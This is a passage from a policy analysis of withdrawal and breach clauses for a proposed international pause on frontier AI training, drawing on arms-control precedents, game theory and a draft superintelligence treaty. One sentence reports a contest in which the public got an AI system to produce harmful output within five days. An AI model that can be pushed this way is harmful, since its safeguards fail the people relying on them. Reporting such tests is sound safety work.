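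Under the 1963 list, North Korea's 1993 withdrawal notice would have been plainly unlawful, because the list included neither military exercises nor requests for inspections. But an American or Israeli air strike on an Iranian nuclear site also fits none of the list's three grounds, although many governments would see it as a better reason to leave than some events that do. A list for an AI pause should therefore include attacks on declared data centres.

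The trigger for countries outside the pause needs particular care. The draft treaty on superintelligence would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. If an H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 300 of them could reach that limit in 100 days. At the draft's price of roughly $500,000 for 16 chips, they would cost less than $10 million. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the limit to train its R1 model, which came out in January 2025.

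If the pause sets a low limit on computing power, some country outside the pause would probably reach it almost immediately, and every member would then be free to leave. Finke assumes a much higher limit, about as much computing power as one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run, so an outsider that reached it would be a real competitor. Drafters who choose a low limit should set a separate, higher trigger for withdrawal, based on the members' own best models.

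A withdrawal clause also has to specify how early the trigger applies. If members have to wait until an outsider finishes training a model, they may have lost their lead by the time they can leave. Finke's example trigger applies once the outsider has the chips and is beginning to build the facilities. This gives earlier warning, but the same chips could be for running existing models, and a member looking for a pretext could cite any large purchase.

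If frontier development has become safe, the agreement should release all parties together, so a finding that the risk has passed should not be a ground for one party to leave. Such a finding could also be wrong. Finke describes a contest in which testers tried to make an AI system produce harmful output in ten test cases. No one succeeded in all ten during the timed sessions, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A similar mistake could restart frontier training too early.

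### Who should review the claim

The United States and China would be the first members of the draft treaty's Executive Council, and neither could outvote the other. If either accused the other of a secret training run, the accused government would be one of the two judges.

The North Korean case suggests that factual findings should be kept separate from political decisions. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council 33 days after North Korea announced its exit, but the Council did not act. A reviewing body for a pause should answer only factual questions, such as whether a training run took place, whether a country outside the pause has enough chips, or whether someone attacked a declared site. If it confirms one of the agreed grounds, a party should be able to leave without a further vote. Inspectors have no special knowledge of a country's supreme interests, and governments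 would be unlikely to accept their opinion on them.

Even a factual review can be slow, so it needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the reviewers miss it. A country with a weak claim will try to delay the inspectors if a missed deadline counts as approval, and a country that has cheated will delay them if it counts as refusal. The fairest rule is probably to decide against whichever country refused access. If both cooperated and the evidence is still unclear, the drafter has to choose whether to risk allowing an unjustified withdrawal or blocking a justified one, and a cautious government would want the benefit of the doubt.

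A government may also be unable to prove a true claim without exposing a spy or an intercepted message. The ABM Treaty offers a partial solution. It set up a consultative commission that worked in secret, and a pause agreement could likewise let governments show intelligence to a few reviewers in private. But neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to share its best sources with a body that includes the other's nationals, so some justified claims would still fail.

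### Letting the grounds decide the speed of an exit

None of these rules can physically keep a country in a pause. After more than twenty years of dispute over North Korea's withdrawal, the country still has nuclear weapons. If a government can lawfully leave only on listed grounds or by passing a review, one that doesn't qualify may leave anyway or cheat in secret.

It therefore makes more sense to let the grounds determine how quickly a party can leave. A party that judges its own reasons would face the long delay meant for a first leaver. The short delay meant for betrayed members would apply only if the reviewers confirmed an event on the list.

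In the pretextual case, the country with the cheaper training method could still leave, but only after a wait that gave the others time to prepare. In the justified case, the country that discovered the hidden data centre could leave quickly if the reviewers confirmed what it had found. If its only evidence came from a spy, it would have to choose between exposing the spy and staying paused while its rival moved ahead.

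## Setting the notice period and the duties of a departing party

Even if members can leave quickly when another member breaks the agreement, the drafter must set an ordinary notice period for everyone else. Some arms control and space treaties can serve as models, with notice periods ranging from three months to a year.

| Treaty | Notice of withdrawal | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article X | 3 months | In force |
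| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XVI | 90 days | In force |
| START, Article XVII | 6 months | No longer in force |
| New START | 3 months | Expired in February 2026 |
| Outer Space Treaty, Article XVI | 1 year | In force |

The NPT's notice period comes from the treaty text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, and the period for chemical weapons comes from the US State Department's *Article XVI Duration and Withdrawal*. START and New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons of Washington and Moscow. Finke gives six months' notice for START, signed in 1991, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives three months for New START, its successor. The figure for the Outer Space Treaty comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft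 treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley.

A notice period restrains only a state that chooses to withdraw. Russia never gave notice of withdrawal from New START, but announced in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty stayed formally in force until it expired three years later, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

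### Why some agreements ask for more warning

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) is the main study of notice periods across different kinds of treaty. Helfer reports that about 60 percent of its random sample of 142 agreements, or roughly 86, had exit clauses. The most common notice periods were twelve months and six months. Finke puts a four-month period at the 28th percentile of the 86, so most of these agreements require longer notice. More than half of the agreements in a sample by Koremenos depart from the Vienna Convention's default of twelve months, as Huysmans and Crombez (2016) note in *Exit Clauses*.

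Peacock and colleagues report that Koremenos and Nau found longer notice periods where the parties had more incentive to defect. Suppose a state gains 10 units a month by ignoring a limit that everyone else still observes, and the others need six months to respond. If it can leave overnight, it gains 60 units. If it has to give six months' notice and complies in the meantime, the others are ready by the day it leaves, and it gains nothing. A notice period therefore removes the gain from a surprise exit while still allowing states to leave. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) argues more generally that details of exit terms, such as the notice period, stop states from using flexibility opportunistically.

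By this reasoning, an AI pause should have a very long notice period, because the temptation to race while others stand still is so strong. But the sample is a poor guide to security treaties. Most of its agreements have only two parties, and Helfer notes that more than half of its security agreements had no exit clause. The arms control treaties in the table mostly require less notice than the typical agreement, even though their members have good reason to fear defection. This is probably because governments also fear being held to a weapons ban while a threat grows, and a short notice period lets them leave quickly. Most states leaving the NPT would also need years to build a bomb, so the other members would have far longer to react than the three months' notice, whereas members of an AI pause would not have that extra time.

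### Two proposals and two threats

The two detailed proposals for an AI agreement choose four months and twelve.

| | Finke | Draft treaty on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Main threat | A country outside the pause catches up | A member leaves in order to race |
| Notice | 4 months | 12 months |
| Extra duties during notice | None proposed | Give up or disable large chip clusters under supervision |
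| After exit | No further duties proposed | Other states may act, in the last resort by force, to stop dangerous AI work |
| Duration | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension | Unlimited |

Finke's four-month notice period matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt site, which draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, would take twelve months. The choice also rests on the assumption that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's chip purchases. If members tracked chips well, they would see the danger earlier and could safely give each other more notice.

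For Finke, four months is close to a maximum. Suppose an outsider starts building today, and members take a month to notice and two more to decide before giving notice. A four-month rule would free them from the pause in month seven, three months after the fastest site could open, though the outsider would still have to train a model there. A twelve-month rule would free them in month fifteen, eleven months after the fastest site could open and three months after a gigawatt site could. On these figures even four months looks slightly long, because it equals the fastest site's whole construction time and leaves none for noticing or deciding.

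The method gives a much shorter notice period, close to zero, for a pause with a low training limit such as the draft treaty's. A country could install the few hundred chips needed to reach that limit in an existing building within weeks. Finke acknowledges that build times could shrink if the agreement restricts smaller data centres.

The draft treaty's twelve-month notice period allows time to certify that the departing state can no longer build dangerous AI. A shorter period would make certification harder, so twelve months is closer to a minimum here. The drafters also expect the United States and China to bring nearly every other country into the agreement or suppress its frontier work, so members would have few outsiders to worry about.

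Finke advises leaving out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could reach the frontier, drawing on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over exits from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. The naval treaty is an odd precedent because it had an exit clause, which Japan used. But no party could leave under that clause for the first fourteen years or so. A five-year pause with no withdrawal clause would work much the same way, because every party would know when it could next leave.

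Such a pause would be fragile if an outsider appeared unexpectedly. A member that wanted to leave would have to argue under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Finke thinks an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members would probably qualify. But parties that dropped the clause because they had considered outsiders could hardly call the change unforeseen. Huysmans and Crombez add that lawyers disagree about whether the rule is valid and when it applies.

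A drafter can address a threat from an outsider without choosing between the two notice periods. An outsider threatens all the members at once, so they could raise the training limit together and remain in the agreement. Finke's proposal assumes that parties will relax the limit in stages, and the draft treaty lets its technical body change the thresholds unless the Executive Council objects. As a fallback, a member could withdraw alone if its partners refused to raise the limit despite a confirmed threat. It could leave after four months or less, while a member leaving for its own reasons would still have to give twelve months' notice.

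### How long the remaining parties need

When a member leaves in order to race, the notice period protects the others only if it is longer than the time they need to decide what to do and to restart. Two months is a fairly optimistic guess for the decision, which would involve several governments and at least one attempt to persuade the departing state to stay. The restart time depends on what capacity remains after the pause. A country with idle data centres and intact research teams might need two months, but one that had to build a new site would need at least four if it matched the fastest build so far, or twelve if it matched the fastest planned gigawatt site.

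The table shows the sum of the two times minus the notice period. The calculation assumes that the remaining parties can start preparing as soon as they have decided, and that they are themselves released by the time they finish preparing. The last column shows what happens if the departing state secretly resumes training on the day it gives notice.

| Restart time of the others | Head start, 3 months' notice | Head start, 4 months' notice | Head start, 12 months' notice | Head start if the leaver cheats from day one |
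|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 month | None | None | 4 months |
| 4 months | 3 months | 2 months | None | 6 months |
| 12 months | 11 months | 10 months | 2 months | 14 months |

Four months' notice is enough if the other parties have kept their data centres ready, but even twelve months is too short if they have dismantled them. A pause that removes more equipment therefore needs a longer notice period, so it makes little sense to negotiate equipment removal and notice separately.

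The figures get worse if one notice period applies to everyone. Suppose the remaining parties have idle data centres, but take two months to decide to leave and must then give twelve months' notice. The first state is free in month twelve and the others in month fourteen. With a four-month notice period, the dates are month four and month six. The first state has a two-month head start either way, so tripling the notice period does not help the others. They could avoid the gap by giving notice on the same day as the first state, before they knew whether it was bluffing, but that can start a cascade of withdrawals.

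The effect of a head start depends on the existing gap between the United States and China. Finke takes American models to be about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and the draft treaty put the gap at around six months in late 2025. If China left with a two-month head start and both countries then advanced at their old speeds, it would still be about five months behind. If the United States left with the same head start, its lead would grow to about nine months. A ten-month head start would put China about three months ahead if it were the one to leave, or the United States about seventeen months ahead if it were.

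China therefore has more reason than the United States to want long notice from the other side. It may also want an easy exit for itself. Setting one notice period for the first country to leave and another for a country that leaves in response would partly reconcile these aims. The United States should not count on keeping its seven-month lead, which could be much smaller by the time either country left. Both would train under the same limit during a pause, and American methods would keep spreading through publications and people changing jobs.

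### Keeping inspectors in place until the last day

The length of notice makes no difference in the table's last column, where the departing state has already resumed training. That state gains from the first day, and a longer notice period only extends the time that neighbours that trust it might wait. Inspectors therefore have to stay until the notice expires.

Helfer explains that every party's obligations continue in full during a notice period, and that the departing state remains responsible for any breach it commits in that time, even after it leaves. It must therefore keep admitting inspectors, but in practice a government that has decided to leave has less reason to do so. North Korea expelled its inspectors before it announced its final exit. A pause agreement should treat any refusal of access during the notice period as grounds for the other parties to use their shorter delay.

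Inspectors also have to watch for preparations that break no rule. The fastest planned gigawatt data centre takes twelve months to build, so a country that gave twelve months' notice could build one in that time and switch it on the day its obligations ended. It could also hire researchers, assemble training data and test its methods on models just below the limit. The notice period would then give the departing country time to prepare, as well as the others. The agreement could therefore bar a departing state from buying chips or building data centres from the day it gives notice. This would treat the parties unequally, since the others could still prepare, but the departing state chose when to give notice.

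### What a state still owes after it has left

Article 70 of the Vienna Convention releases a state that leaves a treaty from any further duty to perform it, but does not cancel rights and obligations that arose while the state was a member. For example, after Trinidad and Tobago denounced the American Convention on Human Rights, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights decided in 2001 that it could still hear complaints about what the country had done before its exit took effect, including acts whose consequences came later.

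A state that trained a forbidden model while it was a member of an AI pause would remain liable after leaving. But such liability usually leads to a ruling or compensation, and the model would still exist. If the state instead trained the model the day after its exit took effect, it would not have violated the agreement.

Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawal from a treaty does not free a state from rules that bind it independently of that treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention repeats this rule and mentions the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids the use of poison gas in war. A country that left the convention would still break international law if it used chemical weapons. No older treaty or custom forbids training a large AI model, so a pause agreement would itself have to create any duties meant to continue after a party withdraws.

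Some existing treaties impose duties that last after a party leaves. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea keeps a departing state bound by the financial and contractual obligations it took on as a member. Many investment treaties go further and protect existing investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after the treaty ends. A pause agreement could similarly keep inspectors in a state's declared data centres for some years after it left. This duty would be lawful because the state would have agreed to it on joining, but it would be much harder to enforce than an investor's claim for money, because inspectors would need the state to let them in.

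After North Korea's exit from the NPT, the UN Security Council tried to give withdrawal more consequences. In Resolution 1887 of September 2009, it promised to consider any future notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It also encouraged countries that export nuclear technology to reserve the right to reclaim their material and equipment if the buyer withdraws from its inspection agreement. Exporters did not have to do so, and the arrangement remains untested because no other state has left the NPT.

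Attaching the duty to the sale could suit AI chips. An exporter could require a buyer to return its chips, or accept continued inspection of them, if the buyer's government left the pause. If the buyer refused, the exporter could not easily repossess thousands of chips, but it could stop supplying repairs and replacements. This would put real pressure on a country that imports its chips, but little on the United States, where several leading chip designers are based, and less and less on China as its own manufacturers improved.

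### Giving up the chips

The draft treaty puts duties on the departing state itself instead of relying on exporters. During the twelve-month notice period, the state must either move its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place outside its territory that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. A cluster is covered if it has more computing power than 16 H100 chips. The state would therefore lose nearly all its capacity to train AI models and to run them on a commercial scale. The drafters say these duties go beyond anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

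If a state complied, the timing problem would largely disappear. It would have no large clusters when its notice expired, so it would need new chips, and the coalition would control most of the supply. Building a data centre would take at least four months, so the state could restart no sooner than sixteen months after giving notice. Even the slowest group in the table would be ready in fourteen.

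However, a state that is leaving to race has the least reason to comply, so the duty may be more useful as an early warning. If the agreement set dates, such as a full inventory within a month and half of the clusters gone by the sixth month, the other states could learn from a missed date, long before the notice period ended, that the departing state intended to keep its chips. A government leaving for a harmless reason, such as objecting to the cost of the secretariat, could show its good faith by meeting the dates.

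A more serious flaw is that Article XV makes no exception for a state that leaves because another has cheated. The betrayed state would still have to wait twelve months and give up its chips, after which it could not restart. The draft offers it other remedies, including sanctions and, as a last resort, an attack on the cheat's data centres. If those failed, or if nobody dared to use them because the cheat had nuclear weapons, the betrayed state would have to choose between obeying a treaty that had stopped protecting it and breaking that treaty itself. A drafter should exempt a state from surrendering its chips once inspectors have confirmed the breach it is responding to.

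Article XII, which covers what the draft calls protective actions, still applies to a state that has left. If there is credible evidence that any country, member or not, is trying to build superintelligence, other states may sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its facilities. Except in emergencies, they are supposed to try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first. They must also state publicly what would make them stop.

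Parties promise not to treat a measured action of this kind as aggression, but a state that has left would probably say the promise no longer bound it. It would see an attack on its data centres as an act of war. The draft's precedent for acting against a former member is the UN sanctions that followed North Korea's first nuclear test, and its drafters concede that sanctions did not stop the programme. A threat to bomb data centres in the United States or China would be even harder to believe.

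### Sharing control of the chips

The draft's commentary suggests three stronger mechanisms, none of them in its main text. All three try to make the departing state's cooperation unnecessary.

American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's chip clusters that would shut them down permanently. If one country left the pause to race, the other could stop it without a missile strike. But either country could also use its switch in a trade dispute or on the eve of a war, so each would have to trust the other to use it only for the agreed reason. A hacker who gained control of a switch could also disable a large part of a country's economy.

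Under a licensing system, new chips would contain locks that disable them unless several parties regularly renew their licences. If the other parties stopped renewing a departing state's licences, its chips would stop working when its last licences ran out. With monthly licences, that would take about a month, so the length of the notice period would matter much less. Licensing is somewhat safer than a switch that destroys clusters, because a lapsed licence can be renewed. Chips made before the system began would have no locks, so inspectors would still have to account for them.

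Parties could also put their largest data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner left the agreement. A small host might find it hard to confiscate a great power's property, and neither the United States nor China would willingly run military AI on foreign soil. The arrangement seems more realistic for the commercial clusters of middle-sized countries.

Much of the hardware for remote control still has to be developed. The draft lists tamper-resistant chip controls among the research governments should start now, and relies in the meantime on inspectors with physical access. A long notice period could weaken hardware locks, because it would give a state in full possession of its chips a year to work out how to remove them. Finke assumes that such controls do not exist and that mainly reputation keeps a great power in the agreement. That is the more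 prudent assumption for a treaty signed soon.

### Whether a government would accept these terms

A government might see little difference between joining an agreement with these exit terms and giving up the right to leave. A clause that required the United States to hand over its data centres when it withdrew would be much harder to defend in the Senate than the NPT's withdrawal clause was. Opponents could say that a rival had designed the arrangement to slow the country down. Finke warns that a state that keeps too little of its sovereignty becomes more likely to violate the agreement, and that this point is easily reached without hardware controls.

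Aaron Scher, one of the draft's four authors, has replied publicly to doubts about the withdrawal clause. Scher expects much negotiation over it and has little confidence in its terms, because the drafters have no special expertise in them. But Scher mainly argues that the text of the clause matters less than the situation around it. In the scenario behind the draft, at least some leaders are very worried about superintelligence, and members work to keep AI hardware away from everyone else. A country that joins gets chips to run existing models, while one that refuses may get none and risks having its AI projects disrupted. Neither refusing nor leaving would therefore be very attractive, regardless of the treaty's terms.

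This is a good answer for most countries. A government with no frontier laboratory would be giving up a right it could hardly use in return for chips it could not otherwise get. It is a weak answer for the United States and China, because the pressure on everyone else comes from them. When they negotiate, there is no coalition yet to deny either one its chips. Each would accept the surrender clause only if it feared superintelligence more than being trapped in the agreement, and a government with that much fear of superintelligence might stay in without so strict a clause.

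The two powers might more plausibly accept a lighter version between themselves. During the notice period, each could keep its chips at home under seal and inspection. It would have to freeze new construction but would not have to destroy anything. The seals would come off when the notice expired. This would give the country that stayed a full year of reliable warning, which is more than any of the arms control treaties in the table offers, though it would not prevent a race. Countries that joined later, and received chips for doing so, could accept the stricter terms as a condition of supply.

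### Terms for coming back

The easiest way for a state to reverse its withdrawal is to cancel the notice, which Article 68 of the Vienna Convention allows at any time before the notice takes effect. But a government that has already destroyed half its clusters gains much less by cancelling. If the agreement requires a departing state to give up its chips, the state should first send them to secure storage abroad, and none should be destroyed until the notice period ends. If the state decided to stay, it could then have the chips back under the usual inspections.

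Many treaties let a state that has left rejoin on the same terms as a new member. Any state can join the NPT at any time, and its membership takes effect the day it deposits its accession documents with one of the treaty's depositary governments. In an AI pause, the same rule would encourage states to leave, train a better model and rejoin with it. The other members would then be bound by a limit that the returning state had already passed.

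Older organisations usually settled what a returning member owed with money. The Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization around 1950 and later returned. Helfer recounts that in such cases everyone agreed to call the absence a temporary halt in participation, and the returning states paid part of the dues for the years they had missed. In a pause, the equivalent debt would be the technical advantage a state gained while outside, and there is no obvious way to repay it. The returning state could promise to delete its new models, but a copy fits on a few storage drives, and inspectors could never be sure they had found every one. It could instead share the models with the other members, which would restore equality but spread the systems the pause was meant to prevent.

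A returning state might also use its absence to bargain for an exemption. Iceland left the whaling convention in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the ban on commercial whaling. Some members objected, but Iceland later resumed commercial whaling. A pause agreement should forbid both new and returning members from making reservations to the training limit.

Very strict conditions for readmission would also be a mistake, since a state with a better model is more dangerous outside the inspections than inside them. The other parties could readmit it to the limits and inspections immediately, but make it wait, perhaps two years, for a vote on the council or for new chips. It could keep its new model under seal in a monitored data centre, where inspectors could at least check that nobody was using it to train a successor. A second withdrawal could require twice the ordinary notice,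 to discourage states from repeatedly leaving to train and then returning.

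## Responding to a breach without ending the whole pause

A party that cheats denies the others the months of warning that a lawful withdrawal would give them. Once the others discover the breach, they can abandon the pause, which also frees the violator from its limits, or punish the violator and keep the limits in place among themselves. Treaty law permits both, and its default rules make it easy for a response to escalate.

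### What Article 60 allows

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention (FCDO 1980) defines a material breach as either a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not permit or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Whether a violation is material depends on the importance of the provision, not the size of the violation. A training run 5 percent over the limit would probably qualify, but a year's unpaid dues would not.

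If one party to a two-party treaty breaches it, the other may suspend some or all of its obligations or end the treaty. With more parties, the options depend on which of them responds.

| Who responds | What they may do |
|---|---|
| All the other parties, unanimously | Suspend or end the treaty, either with the cheat alone or for everyone |
| A party that the breach specially affects | Suspend the treaty between itself and the cheat |
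| Any other party, if one breach radically changes every party's position | Suspend its own obligations towards everyone |

Lawyers usually cite disarmament treaties as examples of the last row, and an AI pause would almost certainly belong there too. In a pause with ten parties, one breach could therefore let each of the other nine suspend the training limit for itself without a vote. That could lead to a series of suspensions even if no party formally withdrew.

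Article 65 of the convention is meant to slow a state's response to a breach. The state must announce what it plans to do and why, then wait at least three months for objections, except "in cases of special urgency". A government that thought a rival was weeks from finishing a powerful model would claim that exception. If another party objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement, and if they haven't reached one after twelve months, either can start a conciliation procedure.

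Under Article 72, the parties to a suspended treaty must still avoid acts that tend to obstruct its resumption. A country wronged by a breach would arguably break this rule if it used the suspension to train a much larger model, since the others would hesitate to go back to a limit it had already passed.

Drafters can replace most of this with the treaty's own rules on breach, which Article 60 leaves intact. They should also require parties to use those rules first, because otherwise an impatient government could skip them and rely on the last row of the table.

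### Three rules for answering a defection

Game theorists study the same problem with repeated games, in which the same players meet round after round and can respond to each other's earlier moves.

The harshest rule is permanent retaliation, under which everyone cooperates until one player defects, and then nobody ever cooperates again. But players may not carry out the threat. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, explain that universal defection also hurts the players who impose it. After a breach, they would all do better to forgive it and resume cooperating, so a player who foresees this has little fear of being punished for defecting. Gan's model raises the same doubt about governments that join a pause because they fear a race.

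Tit for tat is milder. A player cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move, so a cheat that returns to compliance soon regains cooperation. Heitzig and colleagues find the same weakness in this strategy, because both sides would gain by skipping the retaliation when it comes due. *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* notes that reciprocity is also harder to apply among many players than between two. In a ten-party pause, a country that resumed training to punish one cheat would also endanger the eight others that had complied.

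Heitzig and colleagues propose a proportional rule instead. They designed it for countries cutting greenhouse gas emissions, each of which has an agreed target. After every round, the rule sets what each country owes in the next one:

new obligation = target + (own shortfall − average shortfall) × factor

Suppose ten countries each promise to cut 10 units and one cuts only 5. Its shortfall is 5 and the average shortfall is 0.5. With a factor of 1.2, it owes 10 + (5 − 0.5) × 1.2 = 15.4 units in the next round. The other nine owe 9.4 each, so the total is still 100. If every country cuts what it owes, all ten return to 10 units in the round after that.

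The threat is believable because the total stays constant. The nine complying countries have less to do during the punishment, so they gain from it and the cheat cannot persuade them to drop it. The factor only has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. If all the countries benefit equally from the cuts and value a benefit in the next round at 90 percent of the same benefit now, any factor above 1/0.9, or about 1.11, is enough.

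A country that never makes up its shortfall gradually loses the others' cooperation. If it keeps cutting only 5 units, the others owe 9.4 units each, then 8.75, then 8.05, and almost nothing by the twelfth round. The agreement still fails, but the country can stop the decline in any round before that by making up its shortfall.

The proof depends on assumptions that a pause would not meet. Every country has to see what the others contributed after each round, but a secret training run may go unnoticed for months. Contributions can also be of any size, so a cheat can always owe more, but a country in a pause cannot do less than no training. The climate responds to total emissions, whoever produces them, while the danger from AI depends heavily on the single most capable model. Moving computing power from a cheat to nine other countries could therefore change the danger even though the total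 stays the same.

### What false alarms do

Inspectors will sometimes report a violation that did not happen. Suppose that monitoring has a 2 percent chance each month of wrongly flagging any given party, and that there are ten parties. Over twelve months, the probability of at least one false report is 1 − 0.98¹²⁰, or about 91 percent. If nobody may respond until a second, independent check with the same error rate agrees, the monthly probability of a false report that permits a response falls to 0.04 percent for each party, and the yearly probability of at least one among all ten falls to about 5 percent.

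The checks may not be fully independent, because two intelligence agencies can rely on the same defector or misread the same heat signature. The middle row of the table assumes that the second check repeats a quarter of the first one's mistakes for a shared reason.

| Checks that must agree | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Average time to the first one |
|---|---|---|
| One | 91% | 5.5 months |
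| Two, with some shared errors | 47% | 19 months |
| Two, fully independent | 5% | 21 years |

Under permanent retaliation, these times are also how long the pause would last on average if nobody ever cheated. With one check, that average is less than six months. Matching the other country's last move does somewhat better, but after a false alarm, one country retaliates for a breach that never happened, the other retaliates in response, and they can keep alternating until one of them forgives.

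The proportional rule avoids the echo because it compares what a country cut with what it owed in that round, which may differ from its original target. The nine countries that cut 9.4 units in the example have no shortfall, so nobody punishes them for the lower figure. Heitzig and colleagues show that random errors do not build up over time.

A second check makes real violations harder to catch, but the added delay is short. If each check independently detects a real violation with a probability of 80 percent in any month, both detect it in the same month with a probability of 64 percent. The average time to detection rises from 1.25 months to about 1.6. Waiting an extra ten days or so seems worthwhile to keep inspectors' false alarms from ending the pause, provided the second check is quick to carry out.

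### Naval limits that could rise

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the Washington limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, the British Empire and Japan. Article 21, which became known as the escalator clause, let any of the three exceed its own tonnage if it judged that new construction by a country outside these limits materially affected its security. It first had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then make a proportionate increase (treaty text, National Library of New Zealand).

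When the US Senate considered the treaty, senior Americans disagreed about what counted as proportionate. They never settled whether another party's extra light cruisers would entitle the United States to build heavy ones.

The parties used the clause in 1936, in the treaty's last months. The New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) reports that Britain announced it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit, the United States said "very reluctantly" that it would do the same, and Japan said it would keep a matching surplus of destroyers and submarines. A memorandum by Turner and Dooman of the State Department records that the Americans had even suggested that Japan use Article 21. The clause let the three navies keep extra ships without accusing one another of a breach. But Japan had already rejected the whole system of ratios, and the tonnage limits expired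 on schedule that December.

The 1936 treaty among the United States, Britain and France limited the size of ships and guns. The parties had no right to withdraw before it expired at the end of 1942, so they had to rely on its escalator clauses for relief from the limits. One clause automatically raised the limit on battleship guns from 14 inches to 16 if any party to the Washington treaty failed to accept the lower limit by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, and the limit rose.

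The main clause, Article 25, applied when a country outside the treaty built or authorised a ship over the limits. Under the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, a party could then depart from the limits only as far as it thought its security required. It had to state exactly what it planned, and all the parties had to consult to keep the departures small. Three months after the first notice, each party was free to act, subject to anything they had agreed.

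Early in 1938, the three governments received reports that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships, according to Time. They asked Japan, which refused on 12 February to disclose its plans. It argued that sharing such information would achieve little without limits on the total size of fleets, according to the statement reproduced by ibiblio. This left the three governments with only a strong suspicion. In a telegram to London, Hull (1938) admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship and relied on Japan's refusal instead. In a later telegram, the State Department still called Article 26, which dealt with other changes of circumstances, the legally safer ground. But Article 26 only let a party change its building programme for the year, not exceed the size limit.

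The consultation ended on 30 June with a protocol that raised the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Duff Cooper, Britain's navy minister, told Parliament that this was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure the three could agree on (Hansard, 1938). Britain said it would build nothing over 40,000 tons for the time being, and it signed a similar protocol with Germany. Italy joined the main protocol in December, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

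The suspicion was correct, and the *Yamato*, at more than 60,000 tons, was even larger than suspected. Japanese naval circles said in April that they would have to build bigger ships if the Americans did, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*. But their navy had already laid down the *Yamato* nearly five months earlier.

The partial response preserved this agreement. The members kept a common ceiling and continued to exchange information, and more countries accepted the ceiling after it rose. But war broke out in Europe fourteen months later, and the treaty allowed countries at war to suspend it, so nobody can tell how long the arrangement would have lasted. The new ceiling did little to restrain the Americans, since the *Iowa*-class battleships they ordered in 1939 were 45,000 tons, the most it allowed.

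Slow shipbuilding helped a great deal because it gave other countries time to respond. The protocol came about eight months after Japan began the *Yamato*, but the ship was not ready until December 1941. In an AI pause, eight months would be long enough for the length of tasks that models can complete to double twice, at the pace Anthropic reports.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 agreement limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other participants were the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. The agreement was a political commitment rather than a treaty, so Article 60 did not govern it, and its negotiators wrote their own rules for a breach.

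Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, talks over a complaint could last about five weeks. If they failed, the complaining party could stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part", or notify the UN Security Council. The old UN sanctions would return thirty days after that notice unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This procedure, known as snapback, reversed the usual effect of the veto, because a permanent member could use it to restore sanctions on Iran but not to prevent them.

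The United States left the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and had restored sanctions by November, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year. In May 2019 it announced that it would stop observing the caps on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water, and gave the remaining parties sixty days to restore the economic benefits it had lost. It took a further step roughly every two months. In July it enriched uranium beyond the permitted 3.67 percent, in September it dropped limits on centrifuge research, and in November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground site. In January 2020 it gave up the last limit on the number of its centrifuges.

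Iran announced each step and said that it would reverse them all if the benefits returned. This kept the other parties negotiating, and inspectors kept their full access until February 2021. But the Europeans could not make up for American sanctions, so Iran was pressuring governments that could do little to meet its demands. In April 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade.

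Britain, France and Germany opened the Iran nuclear deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not notify the Security Council until August 2025. Their only available punishment was snapback, the return of all the old sanctions at once, which would probably end the deal. Their right to use it was due to expire that October. The sanctions returned in late September, over objections from Iran, Russia and China that the move was unlawful. The United States had tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but most Council members answered that a country that had left the deal could no longer use it.

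Partial response only slowed the end of this agreement. The main limits were gone eight months after Iran's first step, and inspections and a forum for talks were most of what lasted longer. Some steps were easier to reverse than others. Iran could have shipped its extra uranium abroad, as it had in 2015, but its engineers could not unlearn what they had discovered about advanced centrifuges. Similarly, a party to an AI pause could give up new chips, but its researchers could not unlearn new training methods.

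### The end of the INF Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. Routine inspections ended in 2001, after which each side had to rely on its own intelligence to detect violations.

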